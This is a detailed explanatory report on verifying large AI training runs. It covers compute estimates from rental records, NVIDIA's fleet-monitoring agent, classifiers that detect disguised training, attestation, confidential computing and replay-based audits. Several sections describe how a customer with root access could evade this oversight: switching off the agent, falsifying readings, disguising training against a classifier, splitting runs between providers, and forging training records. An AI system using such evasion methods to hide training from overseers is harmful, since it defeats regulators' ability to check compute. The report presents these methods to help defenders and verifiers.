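Heim and colleagues distinguish a theoretical estimate, which uses the hardware's rated speed, from an empirical one, which uses measurements of what the hardware did. The same formula can express both. If a customer has N accelerators for t seconds, each with a peak speed of P operations a second, and uses a fraction U of that speed, the number of operations C is:

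C = N × t × P × U

Suppose a customer rents 1,024 H100s for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds. The H100's peak speed is about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for ordinary 16-bit training. If the GPUs worked at full speed for the entire month, which never happens in practice, U would be 1:

1,024 × 2,592,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations

At a more realistic utilisation of 40 per cent, the total is about 1.05 × 10²⁴, or about 1 per cent of the 10²⁶ threshold. The upper bound is 2.6 per cent of the threshold.

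| Input | Value in the example | Layer that supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of GPUs | 1,024 H100s | The provider's rental records |
| Time | 30 days | The provider's billing records |
| Peak speed | 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second | The chip maker's specification |
| Number format | 16-bit | GPU counters, or the customer's word |
| Utilisation | 40 per cent | DCGM, usually in the guest, or a rough estimate from out-of-band power readings |

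The provider can calculate the upper bound without running anything on the instance, but the right peak speed to use depends on the number format. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so a customer who trained in 8-bit could do up to 5.2 × 10²⁴ operations. A provider that doesn't know the format should use this higher figure.

Even so, the customer is far below the threshold. At full speed in 16-bit arithmetic, these GPUs would need just over three years to reach 10²⁶ operations. The provider can therefore rule out a reportable run on this cluster from its billing records alone, whatever the customer does to the driver.

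Utilisation matters much more on larger rentals. For 20,000 H100s rented for 90 days, the 16-bit upper bound is 1.5 × 10²⁶, which is over the threshold, but at 40 per cent utilisation the total is about 6 × 10²⁵. The customer would have to average more than 65 per cent utilisation to exceed the threshold. The provider therefore needs a reliable measure of utilisation, but the best one comes from software that a customer with root access can change. Power readings could narrow the range, but perhaps not by enough to decide a close case.

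In a still larger example, Heim and colleagues estimate that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 per cent utilisation to reach 10²⁶ operations. At the peak speed used here, that cluster would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, and roughly 38,000 GPUs would be enough to reach 10²⁶. A provider that investigated only rentals of 60,000 or more H100s would therefore miss some customers who could cross the threshold.

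Both kinds of estimate also give only an upper limit on the number of operations in any single run, because a customer may use the same GPUs for several models, for inference or for experiments that it later abandons. To tell which operations belong to one run, the provider needs to know which machines were working together, and the best available evidence of this is traffic between servers.

One provider's total can also understate the computing used to train a model. A customer could start training with one provider, save a checkpoint and continue with another, so that neither provider's total reaches the threshold. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend recording the rate of computing as well as the total. The 1,024 H100s have a combined peak of about 10¹⁸ operations a second, which would be slow for a frontier run. A cluster a hundred times as fast would deserve attention even if the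 customer rented it for only a week.

### NVIDIA's fleet-monitoring software

In December 2025, NVIDIA announced monitoring software for operators of large numbers of GPUs, which it described as optional and installed by customers. The service, now called Fleet Intelligence, was generally available by 13 May 2026, when Converge Digest reported on it. It is free to owners, operators and cloud tenants of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs. Lambda and IREN, which rent out GPUs, tried early versions.

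An agent on each machine sends data to NVIDIA's cloud. Some of this data identifies the machine, such as its hostname, its private and public IP addresses, its kernel, driver and CUDA versions, and the serial number of each GPU. The agent sends these details once, then again whenever they change. It also continually sends DCGM readings, such as power, temperature, memory use, tensor-core activity, NVLink traffic and hardware errors. The published list of what the agent sends doesn't include prompts, training data, code or model weights. NVIDIA has released the agent's source code, so customers can check the list against it.

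Customers see the readings on a dashboard that NVIDIA runs, and cloud providers can see some of them too. According to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes, providers have been able to set their own alerts on tenants' machines since version 1.3, and version 1.4 also shows them an analysis of bursts of GPU errors. NVIDIA gathers anonymous fault data from all the machines in the service and plans to use it to predict failures.

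The administrator of each machine can switch the agent off, disable individual components or have it write readings to local files. NVIDIA's *Usage* guide also lists a command that removes the agent's credentials and the addresses it sends data to, after which it exports nothing to NVIDIA until someone enrols it again. These commands need root access, which the customer has on bare metal or an ordinary virtual machine, but which only the provider has in a managed training service.

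Newer versions of the agent regularly send a signal that they are running, so a dashboard can show when a machine's signal stops. It could stop because the customer removed the agent, the network failed or the machine is off. Since version 1.5, users have also been able to request inventory reports digitally signed by NVIDIA. The signature shows that the report came from NVIDIA and that nobody has changed it since, but NVIDIA's service can only report what the agent sent.

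The launch revived concerns that NVIDIA could track its chips. TechSpot reported that the dashboard shows the physical location of GPUs, while NVIDIA said in its announcement that its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. Both statements can be true because the location comes from a software agent. The agent reports the machine's public IP address, and whoever enrols the machine can add a label for its location. A customer trying to hide a machine's location could enter a false label, route the traffic through another country or not install the agent.

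### Do the readings expose content?

Rahman and Tajdari call the nine NVML readings privacy-preserving because they record only physical effects of the computation, such as heat and power, and give no access to the customer's code, training data or model weights. This is correct in a narrow sense, since nobody could recover a training document from GPU temperature readings taken once a second.

But the readings also show things a company may want to keep secret, including when a large run started and ended, how many GPUs it used and how often it failed. A competitor could use this information to predict the size of the company's next model and when it might be ready. DCGM's readings could reveal more, such as which number formats the company trains in and how efficiently it uses its hardware. Some of the largest compute providers also develop AI models, so a company's provider may be its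 competitor.

Physical measurements can even reveal facts about the model itself. Rahman and Tajdari cite a 2022 experiment in which Maia and colleagues worked out the structure of neural networks from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable. Their sensor, placed beside the cable, can capture much finer detail than software that reports once a second. But the experiment shows that whether a reading is harmless depends on its frequency and precision, as well as on what it measures. Heim and colleagues also warn that some kinds of metadata could expose details of a customer's data.

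They recommend that providers state in their terms of service what data they collect, how they store it and what they use it for. They also suggest that providers notify the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, instead of passing on every reading. That would limit what the government learns, but the provider would still hold the readings, and an attacker or a carelessly granted permission could expose them, as the dashboard key did.

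Providers could avoid much of this risk by collecting less. For compute accounting, a provider needs only totals over weeks or months, not a record of every second. It could reserve detailed monitoring for the few rentals large enough to cross the threshold, and ask those customers to agree to it before they get the machines.

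## Can usage readings identify training that a customer disguises?

A GPU can draw the same power whether it is training a model, serving one to users or simulating the weather, so even a provider with reliable readings has to work out which of these the customer is doing. Researchers call this workload classification, and they have done it accurately on small collections of ordinary jobs. In 2026, Rahman and Tajdari also did it fairly well on training that they had disguised. However, they used at most eight GPUs at a time, and their classifier raised too many false alarms for a provider to treat an alarm as proof.

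### Why training leaves physical signs

For a model with N weights, a forward pass takes about 2N arithmetic operations per token. Training adds a backward pass, which takes about 4N because each layer needs two more matrix products. A model with 7 billion weights therefore needs about 14 billion operations to process a token during inference and 42 billion to train on one.

Rahman and Tajdari treat this as a physical limit on any disguise. A customer can shift the energy use to another time or train less, but can't update the weights without doing the extra work. But the provider doesn't know how many tokens the GPU has processed, and a GPU serving three times as many tokens as a training GPU processes does the same amount of arithmetic.

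Training can be hard to tell apart from other work even with more detailed readings. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 set-ups on an H100 that involved no training, and measured the ratio of arithmetic to data moved to and from memory in each. In 101 of them (35 per cent), the ratio was within the range for training. They had picked difficult cases, so ordinary inference probably overlaps less, but a classifier still has to look at how the readings change over time.

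Training repeats nearly the same step thousands of times, so power draw and utilisation rise and fall in a regular pattern. Memory use typically climbs at the start and then levels off at a high value, because the GPU holds gradients and the optimiser's records as well as the weights. In one common arrangement, all three together take 16 bytes per weight, compared with two bytes for inference, so a model with 7 billion weights needs 112 gigabytes instead of 14, not counting intermediate results. GPUs that train a model together also exchange gradients at every step. Inference tends to be less regular, since users send requests of different lengths at different times.

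### Early results from the MIT Supercloud

Much of the optimism about workload classification comes from research on an MIT cluster that aimed to run the machines more efficiently. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) published recordings of 3,430 deep-learning jobs that they had run on V100 GPUs and labelled by hand. The jobs covered ten kinds of neural network in 26 variants. The challenge was to identify the variant from one minute of seven GPU readings, including utilisation, memory use, temperature and power. Their best classifier was right 93 per cent of the time on a minute from the middle of the job. It was less accurate on the first minute, perhaps because loading data produces similar readings for every model.

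Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, used recordings of the whole job instead of one minute of it. They cut each recording into equal pieces and calculated the average or variation of each reading within each piece. This raised accuracy to above 95 per cent, from 90 per cent for the best classifier given only a short extract.

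Heim and colleagues cite the 95 per cent figure as evidence that providers could classify workloads, but they give three reasons why it may not carry over to a commercial cloud. The study's researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, so the software and data were probably more uniform than customers' would be. They also used few hardware configurations. Finally, even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high if a provider uses the result to report customers to a regulator.

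The task was also different. All the labelled jobs were AI training, so a classifier could score 95 per cent without being able to tell training from inference. The score may also be somewhat inflated. Weiss and colleagues had 19,481 recordings from the 3,430 jobs, because a job on several GPUs produced several recordings, which are likely to resemble one another. They don't mention keeping each job's recordings together when they split the data between building the classifier and testing it, so the classifier may have been tested on recordings very similar to those used to build it.

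### A classifier for training

Rahman and Tajdari tested whether it is possible to tell when a GPU is training a model, which is the question that matters for oversight. They made 1,404 runs on nine types of NVIDIA GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training runs, 421 of them disguised. Another 352 were inference, and the remaining 185 included scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle GPUs. The average run lasted less than three minutes.

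The paper gives the number of distinct workloads as 152, 149 and 162 in different places. The run counts add up, so this is probably a bookkeeping error that doesn't affect the accuracy figures.

The classifier divides the nine NVML readings, taken once a second, into overlapping 30-second windows. It describes each window with 166 numbers, such as the average power, how much the power varied and how closely the readings resembled those a few seconds earlier. It then labels each window using a random forest, which combines the results of 400 decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no tests, into a probability that the GPU is training.

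The classifier labelled 98.2 per cent of windows correctly. It identified 98.9 per cent of training windows (its recall) and wrongly labelled 3.06 per cent of other windows as training (its false-positive rate). Rahman and Tajdari present these figures as a baseline without disguises, but the figures cover 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, so they must include nearly all the disguised ones.

The test windows always came from runs the classifier hadn't seen, though it could have seen other runs of the same program. When Rahman and Tajdari excluded every run of an ordinary workload from training, average accuracy was still 97.6 per cent. When trained on eight of the nine GPU models, the classifier was more than 99 per cent accurate on the remaining one, whichever it was. But a classifier trained on a single consumer GPU often scored below 50 per cent on data-centre chips, so a provider would need examples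 from several kinds of GPU.

### Five rounds of disguises

Rahman and Tajdari then ran five rounds in which they designed new disguises to exploit the classifier's weaknesses, then retrained it on examples of them. The table shows the share of disguised training that the classifier detected at each stage. For the fourth column, they retrained the classifier on other disguises but not on the one being tested.

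| Round | Kind of disguise | Before retraining | Retrained without this disguise | Retrained with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how heavily the GPU works | 6–96% | 59–100% | 100% |
| 2 | Using less memory or imitating other workloads | 20–95% | 80–100% | 100% |
| 3 | Mixing training with inference | 48–57% | 87–100% | 100% |
| 4 | Combined methods on one GPU | 83–100% | 98–100% | 100% |
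| 4 | Spreading the work over several GPUs | 71–100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | Using knowledge of the classifier's workings | 6–100% | 43–87% | 100% |

The last column is the least useful to a provider, since a customer with a successful disguise won't supply labelled examples of it. Rahman and Tajdari emphasise the fourth column, where the average over all 20 families of disguise was 92.2 per cent, but in that test the classifier had usually learned from similar disguises in the same round. The third column is closer to what a provider would face when a customer invents a new disguise. In that column, the classifier missed about half the disguised training in round 3. It did better against the new disguises of round 4, which suggests that some of what it had learned carried over.

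In round 5 the attacker could examine the classifier. The 43 per cent figure is for disguised LoRA fine-tuning, which changes few weights and so leaves a faint trace, while the 87 per cent figure is for fine-tuning whole models. The higher figure is probably more relevant to frontier training, which sets every weight. Evading the classifier didn't always require knowledge of it. One simple disguise from round 1 escaped detection about 40 per cent of the time even after the classifier had learned from the other disguises.

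Rahman and Tajdari conclude that defenders have the advantage, partly because disguising training wastes computing. A customer who trains for only a fifth of the time needs five times as many GPU-hours. They argue that this would be uneconomic at the frontier, but they didn't measure the cost there. A company that already runs a large inference service would waste less, because it needs the inference anyway.

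Some disguises increased power use outside the GPU. On the desktop computer with a smart plug, four families of disguise made the main processor work hard, so the computer drew 180 to 230 watts more than the GPU reported. For ordinary AI and scientific work, the difference was 68 to 80 watts. An extra 150 watts would be harder to notice on a server that draws several kilowatts.

### How many alarms would be correct?

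Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms if few of the machines it monitors are training. If a share p of the machines are training, the recall is R and the false-positive rate is F, the share of alarms that are correct is:

pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

The table applies Rahman and Tajdari's reported rates to 10,000 machines, as if the classifier gave one verdict per machine.

| Share of machines training | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
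|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 306 | 3% |
| 1% | 99 | 303 | 25% |
| 10% | 989 | 275 | 78% |
| 50% | 4,945 | 153 | 97% |

In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, where 62 per cent of the runs were training, 97.4 per cent of the windows labelled as training were in fact training. That share would be much lower for a provider whose GPUs mostly do inference, and lower still if customers disguised their training. If 1 per cent of machines are training and the classifier detects only 43 per cent of them, about one alarm in eight is correct.

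A day has 2,880 separate 30-second windows and the classifier labels each one, so at the reported rate a machine that never trains would set off about 88 false alarms a day. These errors probably aren't independent, because an inference program that resembles training in one window is likely to resemble it in the next. Waiting until most of the windows in an hour looked like training would therefore help little with a customer running such a program, though it would remove almost all the false alarms if the errors were independent. Rahman and Tajdari don't report how the errors were spread over programs, and their tests left out inference services with many simultaneous users, which are common in real data centres.

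A provider can improve its chances of detecting disguised training by choosing which machines to monitor. Heim and colleagues suggest starting with a list of the hardware configurations that could train a frontier model efficiently, since the customers who rent those are the most likely to be training. The provider would verify each customer's identity, ask what they intend to run, and use the classifier to check the answer. Most training is lawful and would be expected on a cluster declared for it, but the provider would need an explanation if the classifier detected training on a cluster declared for inference.

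The provider could then look at several days of readings and the traffic between servers, and estimate how much computing the customer has used. It would also have to ask the customer, who may have an innocent reason, such as fine-tuning a model at night when few people are using it. Rahman and Tajdari point out that the classifier's threshold is adjustable. A regulator looking for secret training might accept many false alarms to miss fewer runs, while a provider that doesn't want to offend its customers would probably accept missing more runs to avoid false alarms.

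### Measurements that don't rely on NVML

All these results depend on accurate readings, which a customer with root access can falsify. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, look for evidence that would remain reliable even if an adversary controlled both the server and the GPU. They send the GPU extra work and time its responses. If the GPU is busy with something else, the responses arrive late.

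Three of their four tests use calculations that occupy different parts of the chip: a search that many cores can share, a long chain of steps that must run in order, and a set of large matrix products for the tensor cores. The fourth test fills 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data and, at unpredictable moments, requests a calculation that needs this data. If another program has pushed the data out into the server's main memory, the answer takes longer. The difference was more than 350 milliseconds, which is easy to detect. A language model with 72 billion parameters displaced part of the data and caused a visible delay.

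The first three tests use extra power and slow down the customer's own work. The memory test uses little power but leaves only 20 gigabytes free on an 80-gigabyte H100, so it seems best suited to GPUs that are supposed to be idle. Monfared and colleagues also propose identifying the GPU's model from its characteristic rounding errors, though this can't distinguish two GPUs of the same model.

These tests can show that a GPU is busy, but not that it is training. Monfared and colleagues ran them alongside language models doing inference. They left the choice of thresholds to future work, so they did not measure error rates. The tests couldn't replace a classifier, but they might expose a GPU that is working while its usage readings show it as idle.

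WAVE, a system that Xu and colleagues published in 2026, uses much more detailed readings. According to Rahman and Tajdari, it uses 24 hardware counters for each compute kernel and identifies families of inference workloads with 87 to 93 per cent accuracy. It gets the counters from Nsight Compute, which is too slow to leave on during a customer's run. Even a short sample from one GPU would make the other GPUs in a parallel job wait. WAVE's accuracy can't be compared directly with the 98.2 per cent, because WAVE distinguishes between kinds of inference.

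### From eight GPUs to thousands

Rahman and Tajdari ran all their tests within single machines, on models of up to 70 billion parameters, while a frontier run can involve thousands of machines. They expect training to remain recognisable at that scale because the GPUs have to communicate so much. Their results offer some support, since the classifier detected at least 99.6 per cent of disguised training that ran on several GPUs, even when it hadn't seen the disguise before.

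Rahman and Tajdari say that the classifier learned to recognise the traffic between GPUs over NVLink. None of the nine readings measures that traffic, so the classifier must have picked up indirect effects, perhaps on power or utilisation. When gradients cross a network between servers, the timing is different, and these effects may be weaker or stronger. A provider would have to test this on its own clusters. It would also have to test chips from companies other than NVIDIA, and disguises in code written for the GPU itself, since Rahman and Tajdari's were all in PyTorch.

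Some undisguised training is harder to recognise than anything Rahman and Tajdari tested. Their categories of ordinary training don't include reinforcement learning, in which a language model generates many answers, a program scores them, and the developer's system adjusts the weights to make good answers more likely. Developers often generate the answers on separate GPUs, which are doing inference. A provider that classified each machine separately might count only the GPUs that update the weights and greatly underestimate the size of the run.

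A large cluster gives the provider more machines to compare. At the reported false-positive rate, 1,000 GPUs doing inference would set off about 31 alarms at any one time, while 1,000 GPUs training under the most successful disguise would set off about 430. But this calculation also assumes that errors on different GPUs are independent. Large customers often run the same program on all their GPUs, so the classifier may be right or wrong about the whole cluster at once.

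### Runs split between providers

Structuring means splitting a training run between providers so that none of them sees enough computing to report. The term comes from the way money launderers break up bank deposits. Seferis and Fist (2025) argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring* that this can be detected. Rahman and Tajdari explain that this argument depends on each provider being able to classify the workloads on its own machines. If a customer successfully disguises the work at one provider, that part of the run is missing from the total computing counted.

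Heim and colleagues think that splitting a run would be impractical for the most advanced models. A new generation usually needs about ten times as much computing as the last, so if regulators set the threshold just above existing models, the customer would need more than ten providers to keep each provider's share below it. Few providers had that much capacity in 2024. But the argument is weaker for a run that only just crosses the threshold. A customer could divide 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations equally between two providers, and each would see 7.5 × 10²⁵, below the old US threshold of 10²⁶.

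To add up the parts of a split training run, providers would have to share information about their customers with competitors, which raises problems of confidentiality and antitrust law. Heim and colleagues propose a secure system for exchanging this information. It would still depend on the least capable classifier. If a customer split 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations equally among three providers and one of them mistook its share for inference, the combined total would be 8 × 10²⁵, and the run would appear below the threshold.

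## Can the software stack prove what was run?

A customer with root access can falsify the power, heat and memory readings that a classifier uses to infer training. A verifier (the provider, a regulator or an outside auditor) could instead ask for direct evidence of the software. Attestation provides some of this evidence through a signed, hardware-rooted statement of which software a machine has loaded. It can establish that a server started from a particular image with an unmodified driver, but not what the customer's script then did. Methods that might fill this gap have so far worked only on small models or single operations.

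### From start-up to a signed record

Attestation uses hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, called a hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. Changing a single character in a GPU driver changes its hash completely.

When a server with this feature starts, a small program in its firmware runs first. Before it launches the next program, it calculates that program's hash and adds it to a record in protected hardware, which can be a separate security chip or part of the processor. The next program does the same for the one after it, and so on up to the Linux kernel. Engineers call this measured boot. Software can add to the record but can't erase an entry without restarting the machine. A simple way to achieve this is to keep one running value r and update it at each stage:

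r_new = H(r_old ‖ H(next program))

H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two numbers end to end. A customer who modifies the kernel can make it misreport everything that happens afterwards. But the program that launched the kernel has already updated r with the modified kernel's hash, and the kernel has no practical way to find further entries that would bring r back to the expected value.

The verifier sends the machine a new random number for each check. The protected hardware signs this number together with the record, using a private key that ordinary software can't read. Because the number changes each time, the customer can't reuse an old signed statement. The verifier checks the signature and compares the record with its reference values, the published hashes that approved software should produce. Unlike package signatures, which help customers check where their own files came from,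 attestation lets somebody else check what a machine loaded.

Secure boot is stricter than measured boot, which only records what starts. It aims to stop a chip from running system software that lacks approval. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat it as a prerequisite for any verification that AI chips carry out themselves. The chip maker normally gives the approval, although they think a verifier who distrusts the maker could perhaps take over that role by revoking the maker's keys. They also want secure boot to be at least tamper-evident, so that nobody, including the customer, can disable it without leaving traces.

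### Why standard images help

A verifier who compares hashes learns only whether they match. A mismatch could come from a tampered driver or from a corrected spelling mistake in a settings file. The verifier therefore needs a list of reference values, and standard images keep that list short. A provider with 20 images could publish 20 sets of reference values and add new ones with each release.

Custom systems have no such limit. More than 60 packages changed version between the July 2026 AWS image and the one before it. If customers could choose whether to update each of 60 packages, these two releases alone would allow 2⁶⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁸. A customer could register a custom image with the verifier in advance, but somebody would have to examine it then and again after every security update. The frontier developers most likely to build their own images are probably also the least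 willing to show them to outsiders.

With attestation, a customer can still replace the standard image, but the next check will detect the replacement. Passing the check is good evidence of what was run only if the approved image withholds root access. On an ordinary AWS image, a customer could start the machine, pass the check, and then log in and load a modified driver without changing the start-up record.

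The list of reference values also needs updating. An image with a serious driver flaw has the same hash before and after NVIDIA announces the flaw, and an attack that exploits the flaw after boot leaves no entry in the boot record. A careful verifier would therefore remove the image from the list, but this would disrupt honest customers in the middle of a long run.

### Confidential computing for GPUs

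Attestation alone doesn't stop the provider from reading the customer's data. Confidential computing, which hides a running workload's memory from the machine's operator, normally comes with attestation so that customers can confirm the protection is on before they send anything secret. According to Heim and colleagues, NVIDIA's H100 and data-centre processors from AMD and Intel have the necessary hardware, and providers increasingly offer confidential computing through services such as AWS's Nitro Enclaves.

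A training job uses both a main processor and GPUs, so protecting only the processor or only the GPUs isn't enough. Monfared and colleagues describe a machine with a protected processor and an ordinary GPU. A monitoring program on the processor could keep a faithful log, but it couldn't confirm that the GPU was behaving correctly. NVIDIA's confidential mode connects the processor and the GPU through a vendor-supported secure channel. A verifier then needs evidence about both chips, because genuine evidence from the processor doesn't cover the GPU's firmware.

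Confidential computing can also help two parties who don't trust each other. Suppose a regulator has secret test questions about biological weapons and a developer has secret model weights. In the procedure Baker and colleagues describe, both parties first examine the test program. They then encrypt their data so that only this program, on particular hardware, can use it. The hardware runs the program and signs the result. If the program can output only "pass" or "fail", it can leak little about the weights. The UK AI Security Institute has run confidential safety evaluations of this general kind in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy-software non-profit.

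The procedure suits a test because a test is a short program with a small output. It is harder to apply to a training run, which lasts for months, has its code changed by engineers along the way, and outputs an entire model.

### What a matching image leaves unproved

Even if attestation shows that 1,000 servers all started from an approved PyTorch image, the customer could be training a speech recogniser, fine-tuning a language model on virus genomes or serving a chatbot. PyTorch executes whatever script it receives, and the script isn't part of the image. Monfared and colleagues make the same objection to the attestation tools of Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, which can verify a workload's origin and isolation but don't reveal how it uses the GPU.

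A verifier could extend the evidence in several ways.

| Remedy | What the verifier learns | What remains open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the customer's container as well | Which code started | What the code does with data and settings it reads later | Someone has to read the code |
| Allow only approved training programs | Which operations the customer could request | What the customer taught the model with them | Researchers can't change the training method freely |
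| Record the run for later checking | Whether the recorded steps produce the final model | Whether the developer also did unrecorded work | Storage and repeated computing |

Measuring the container adds the customer's code to the signed record. But a script can read a settings file, download more code or load a dataset after it starts, so the record would have to include those too. Baker and colleagues propose workload certificates, in which the chip signs a statement that a particular model came from particular code and data. They say developers have already released a limited open-source version. Model weights and data remain difficult to recognise if a customer has disguised them, for instance by scrambling them in memory. Even an exact hash of the code is useful only to someone who has read the code and knows what it does.

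A customer could also hide the training of a forbidden model by deleting its certificate or never creating one. Baker and colleagues think permanent secure boot might prevent this, because the approved system software would then issue a certificate for everything the chip ran. That is a much stronger requirement than accepting proof from customers who choose to give it.

A provider that allows only approved training programs can avoid some of these difficulties. Tinker, a training API, already comes close to this. If its provider attested the training code and logged customers' requests, an auditor could learn which model the customer trained, on which tokens and for how many steps. The customer could still teach the model almost anything, so someone would have to examine the data. A fixed list of operations would also rule out the compute kernels and methods of dividing a model across GPUs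 that frontier developers write for themselves.

### Checking a run by repeating parts of it

A verifier who can't watch a training run might be able to repeat part of it afterwards. Rahman and Tajdari mention Shavit's 2023 proposal for verifying compliance with rules on large training runs, one of several proposals that depend on knowing what developers do with their chips. Later schemes require a record detailed enough to check. The developer regularly saves a checkpoint, which contains the weights and the optimiser's records, and keeps the code, the data order and the random seeds. The developer gives the verifier a hash of each checkpoint so the verifier can detect later changes. The verifier picks a segment, loads the checkpoint at its start, repeats the training steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

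If a fraction f of the segments are false and the verifier repeats k segments at random, the chance of catching at least one false segment is about:

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 1 per cent of segments are false, a verifier who repeats 100 of them has a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one, and repeating 300 raises that to 95 per cent. But a cheat may need only one false segment, for example to swap in weights from a secret run. A 90-day run with hourly checkpoints has 2,160 segments, so repeating 22 of them would give about a 1 per cent chance of picking the false one. On the 16,000-GPU cluster in the earlier example, repeating those 22 hours would take 352,000 GPU-hours, or about two weeks on 1,000 GPUs.

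Proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, chooses the segments more carefully. The verifier repeats those in which the weights changed most, because honest training is assumed to change them gradually. Others then found ways to forge the record. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) explain in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* that errors from differences between GPUs make such forgeries possible. A verifier has to accept small discrepancies because even an honest repeat on another GPU produces slightly different weights, and a forger can exploit that tolerance.

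Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud suggested in 2023 that a verifier could test whether each checkpoint had temporarily memorised the data the model had just seen. This avoids repeating the whole segment, but the developer must share sensitive data with the verifier. Srivastava and colleagues also doubt that models always memorise recent data.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) reduces the work by having two providers train the same model independently. The client accepts the result if their final hashes match. Otherwise, a referee finds where the two runs first diverged. Suppose the run has 8,000 steps and each provider saved 20 checkpoints, 400 steps apart. The referee compares the checkpoint hashes to find the 400-step segment where the disagreement began. Both providers repeat that segment, saving a checkpoint every 20 steps, and then repeat the disputed 20 steps one at a time. In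 total, each provider repeats about 5 per cent of the run. The referee then compares hashes of the operations within the disputed step and recomputes only the one that differs.

With 100 checkpoints instead of 20, each provider would repeat only about 1 per cent of the run, but storage for a model with 8 billion weights would rise from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes. Hashing each checkpoint of a model that size takes only about 15 seconds on the computer that Arun and colleagues used. The client gets a correct result if at least one provider is honest.

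Paying for two full runs could make sense for a small company that fine-tunes a model with a provider it doesn't know. It is hard to imagine for a frontier developer, since one run may take most of its hardware. A regulator could still use the method of settling disputes, which lets a court with very little computing power decide which of two companies is wrong.

Cryptographic proofs would let anyone check a computation quickly without repeating it. The developer would produce a short mathematical proof that the computation was correct. Arun and colleagues estimate that making such a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much work as the computation itself. Srivastava and colleagues found that one proof system took 22 minutes for a single training step of a small image model, compared with 6 seconds for their own method.

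### Why the same code can give different weights

Comparing hashes works only if an honest rerun produces exactly the same numbers, but rounding can make the results depend on the order of additions. Near 10⁸, adjacent 32-bit floating-point numbers are 8 apart, so 10⁸ + 1 rounds to 10⁸. As a result, (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ gives 0, while (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 gives 1.

A library update can change the order of additions, as can a different number of GPUs, because the GPUs then add their gradients in a different sequence. If even one bit of the weights changes, the checkpoint has a new hash. The verifier therefore needs the developer's exact software. Standard images are also useful here, because one image identifier can stand for thousands of version numbers. *CRIUgpu* (2025), a paper on saving and restoring the state of GPU programs, notes that Megatron-LM, a framework for training large language models,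 is intended to produce identical checkpoints when a job runs twice in the same hardware and software environment.

Providers stop supporting old images, however, so these may not be available for long. An auditor who arrived a year after a run might need special permission to start the same image, and would then be running software with known flaws.

Different chips cause further trouble. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example with four multiplications in 16-bit arithmetic:

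65,504 × 1 + 1 × 0.001 − 65,504 × 1 + 1 × 0.001

The exact answer is 0.002. They report that an NVIDIA A100 returns 0.0020, while an L40S returns 0 because it loses the small numbers when adding them to the large ones. This is slightly puzzling because they also found that the two chips' generations add products in the same way. They did find a clear difference between the A100's generation, which adds 16 products in two groups of eight, and the H100's, which adds all 16 in a single stage and keeps one more bit of precision.

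Srivastava and colleagues trained identical models on three types of NVIDIA GPU. Their trainer calculates in 64-bit arithmetic and rounds to 32 bits after each layer, which removes most of the differences between chips. Rounding fails when a value lies almost exactly between two 32-bit numbers. Similarly, if one GPU gets 0.4999999 and another gets 0.5000001, rounding to whole numbers gives 0 and 1. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded in such cases, and the auditor rounds the same way.

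They tested this on ResNet-50, an image model with 23 million weights, and on GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. Every pairing of the three GPU types gave exactly the same weights. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times. The compressed record of rounding decisions took up 18 to 96 megabytes per training step. At 96 megabytes per step, the full ResNet-50 run of 100 passes through its data would need about 7.5 terabytes, and ResNet-50 is tiny by current standards. It may be possible to shrink the record a lot, because the auditor used only 20 to 25 of the tens or hundreds of millions of decisions recorded at each step.

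The record also leaves a dishonest trainer a little freedom to choose which way to round in close cases. The trainer could use this to produce many slightly different models and keep the one they prefer. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this isn't enough to plant a chosen backdoor, because the trainer still has to use the agreed data and settings, but they leave a full analysis to later work.

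Arun and colleagues took another approach and wrote a library, RepOps, that performs additions in the same order on every GPU. This slowed large matrix products by less than 30 per cent, but it slowed both training and inference by about 60 per cent on a Llama model with 1 billion weights. At that rate, a 90-day run would take 144 days, which few frontier developers would accept voluntarily.

Badash and colleagues have the auditor do the extra work instead. Their program imitates the GPU's tensor cores on an ordinary processor, and it matched the GPU exactly in 100,000 random multiplications of small matrices. The developer doesn't have to slow the run or change any code, and the auditor needs to know only which GPU the developer used. But the program doesn't yet reproduce a whole model, since it leaves out operations such as attention. To check a real run, an auditor would also have to know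 how cuBLAS had divided each large matrix multiplication into small ones. The program is also slow on an ordinary processor, though this matters less if the auditor checks only one disputed operation.

### What confidential computing hides from the provider

Some customers want confidential computing because they don't trust their provider, or fear an intruder who takes over its hypervisor. Encrypting the guest's memory is meant to stop both from reading model weights. Heim and colleagues add that this encryption could stop governments from forcing a provider to hand over a foreign customer's data, since the provider wouldn't be able to read it.

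For the same reason, a provider couldn't inspect memory for changing weights, which might otherwise become a direct sign of training. It would still have its rental records and out-of-band readings, so it could calculate an upper bound on how much computation the customer ran.

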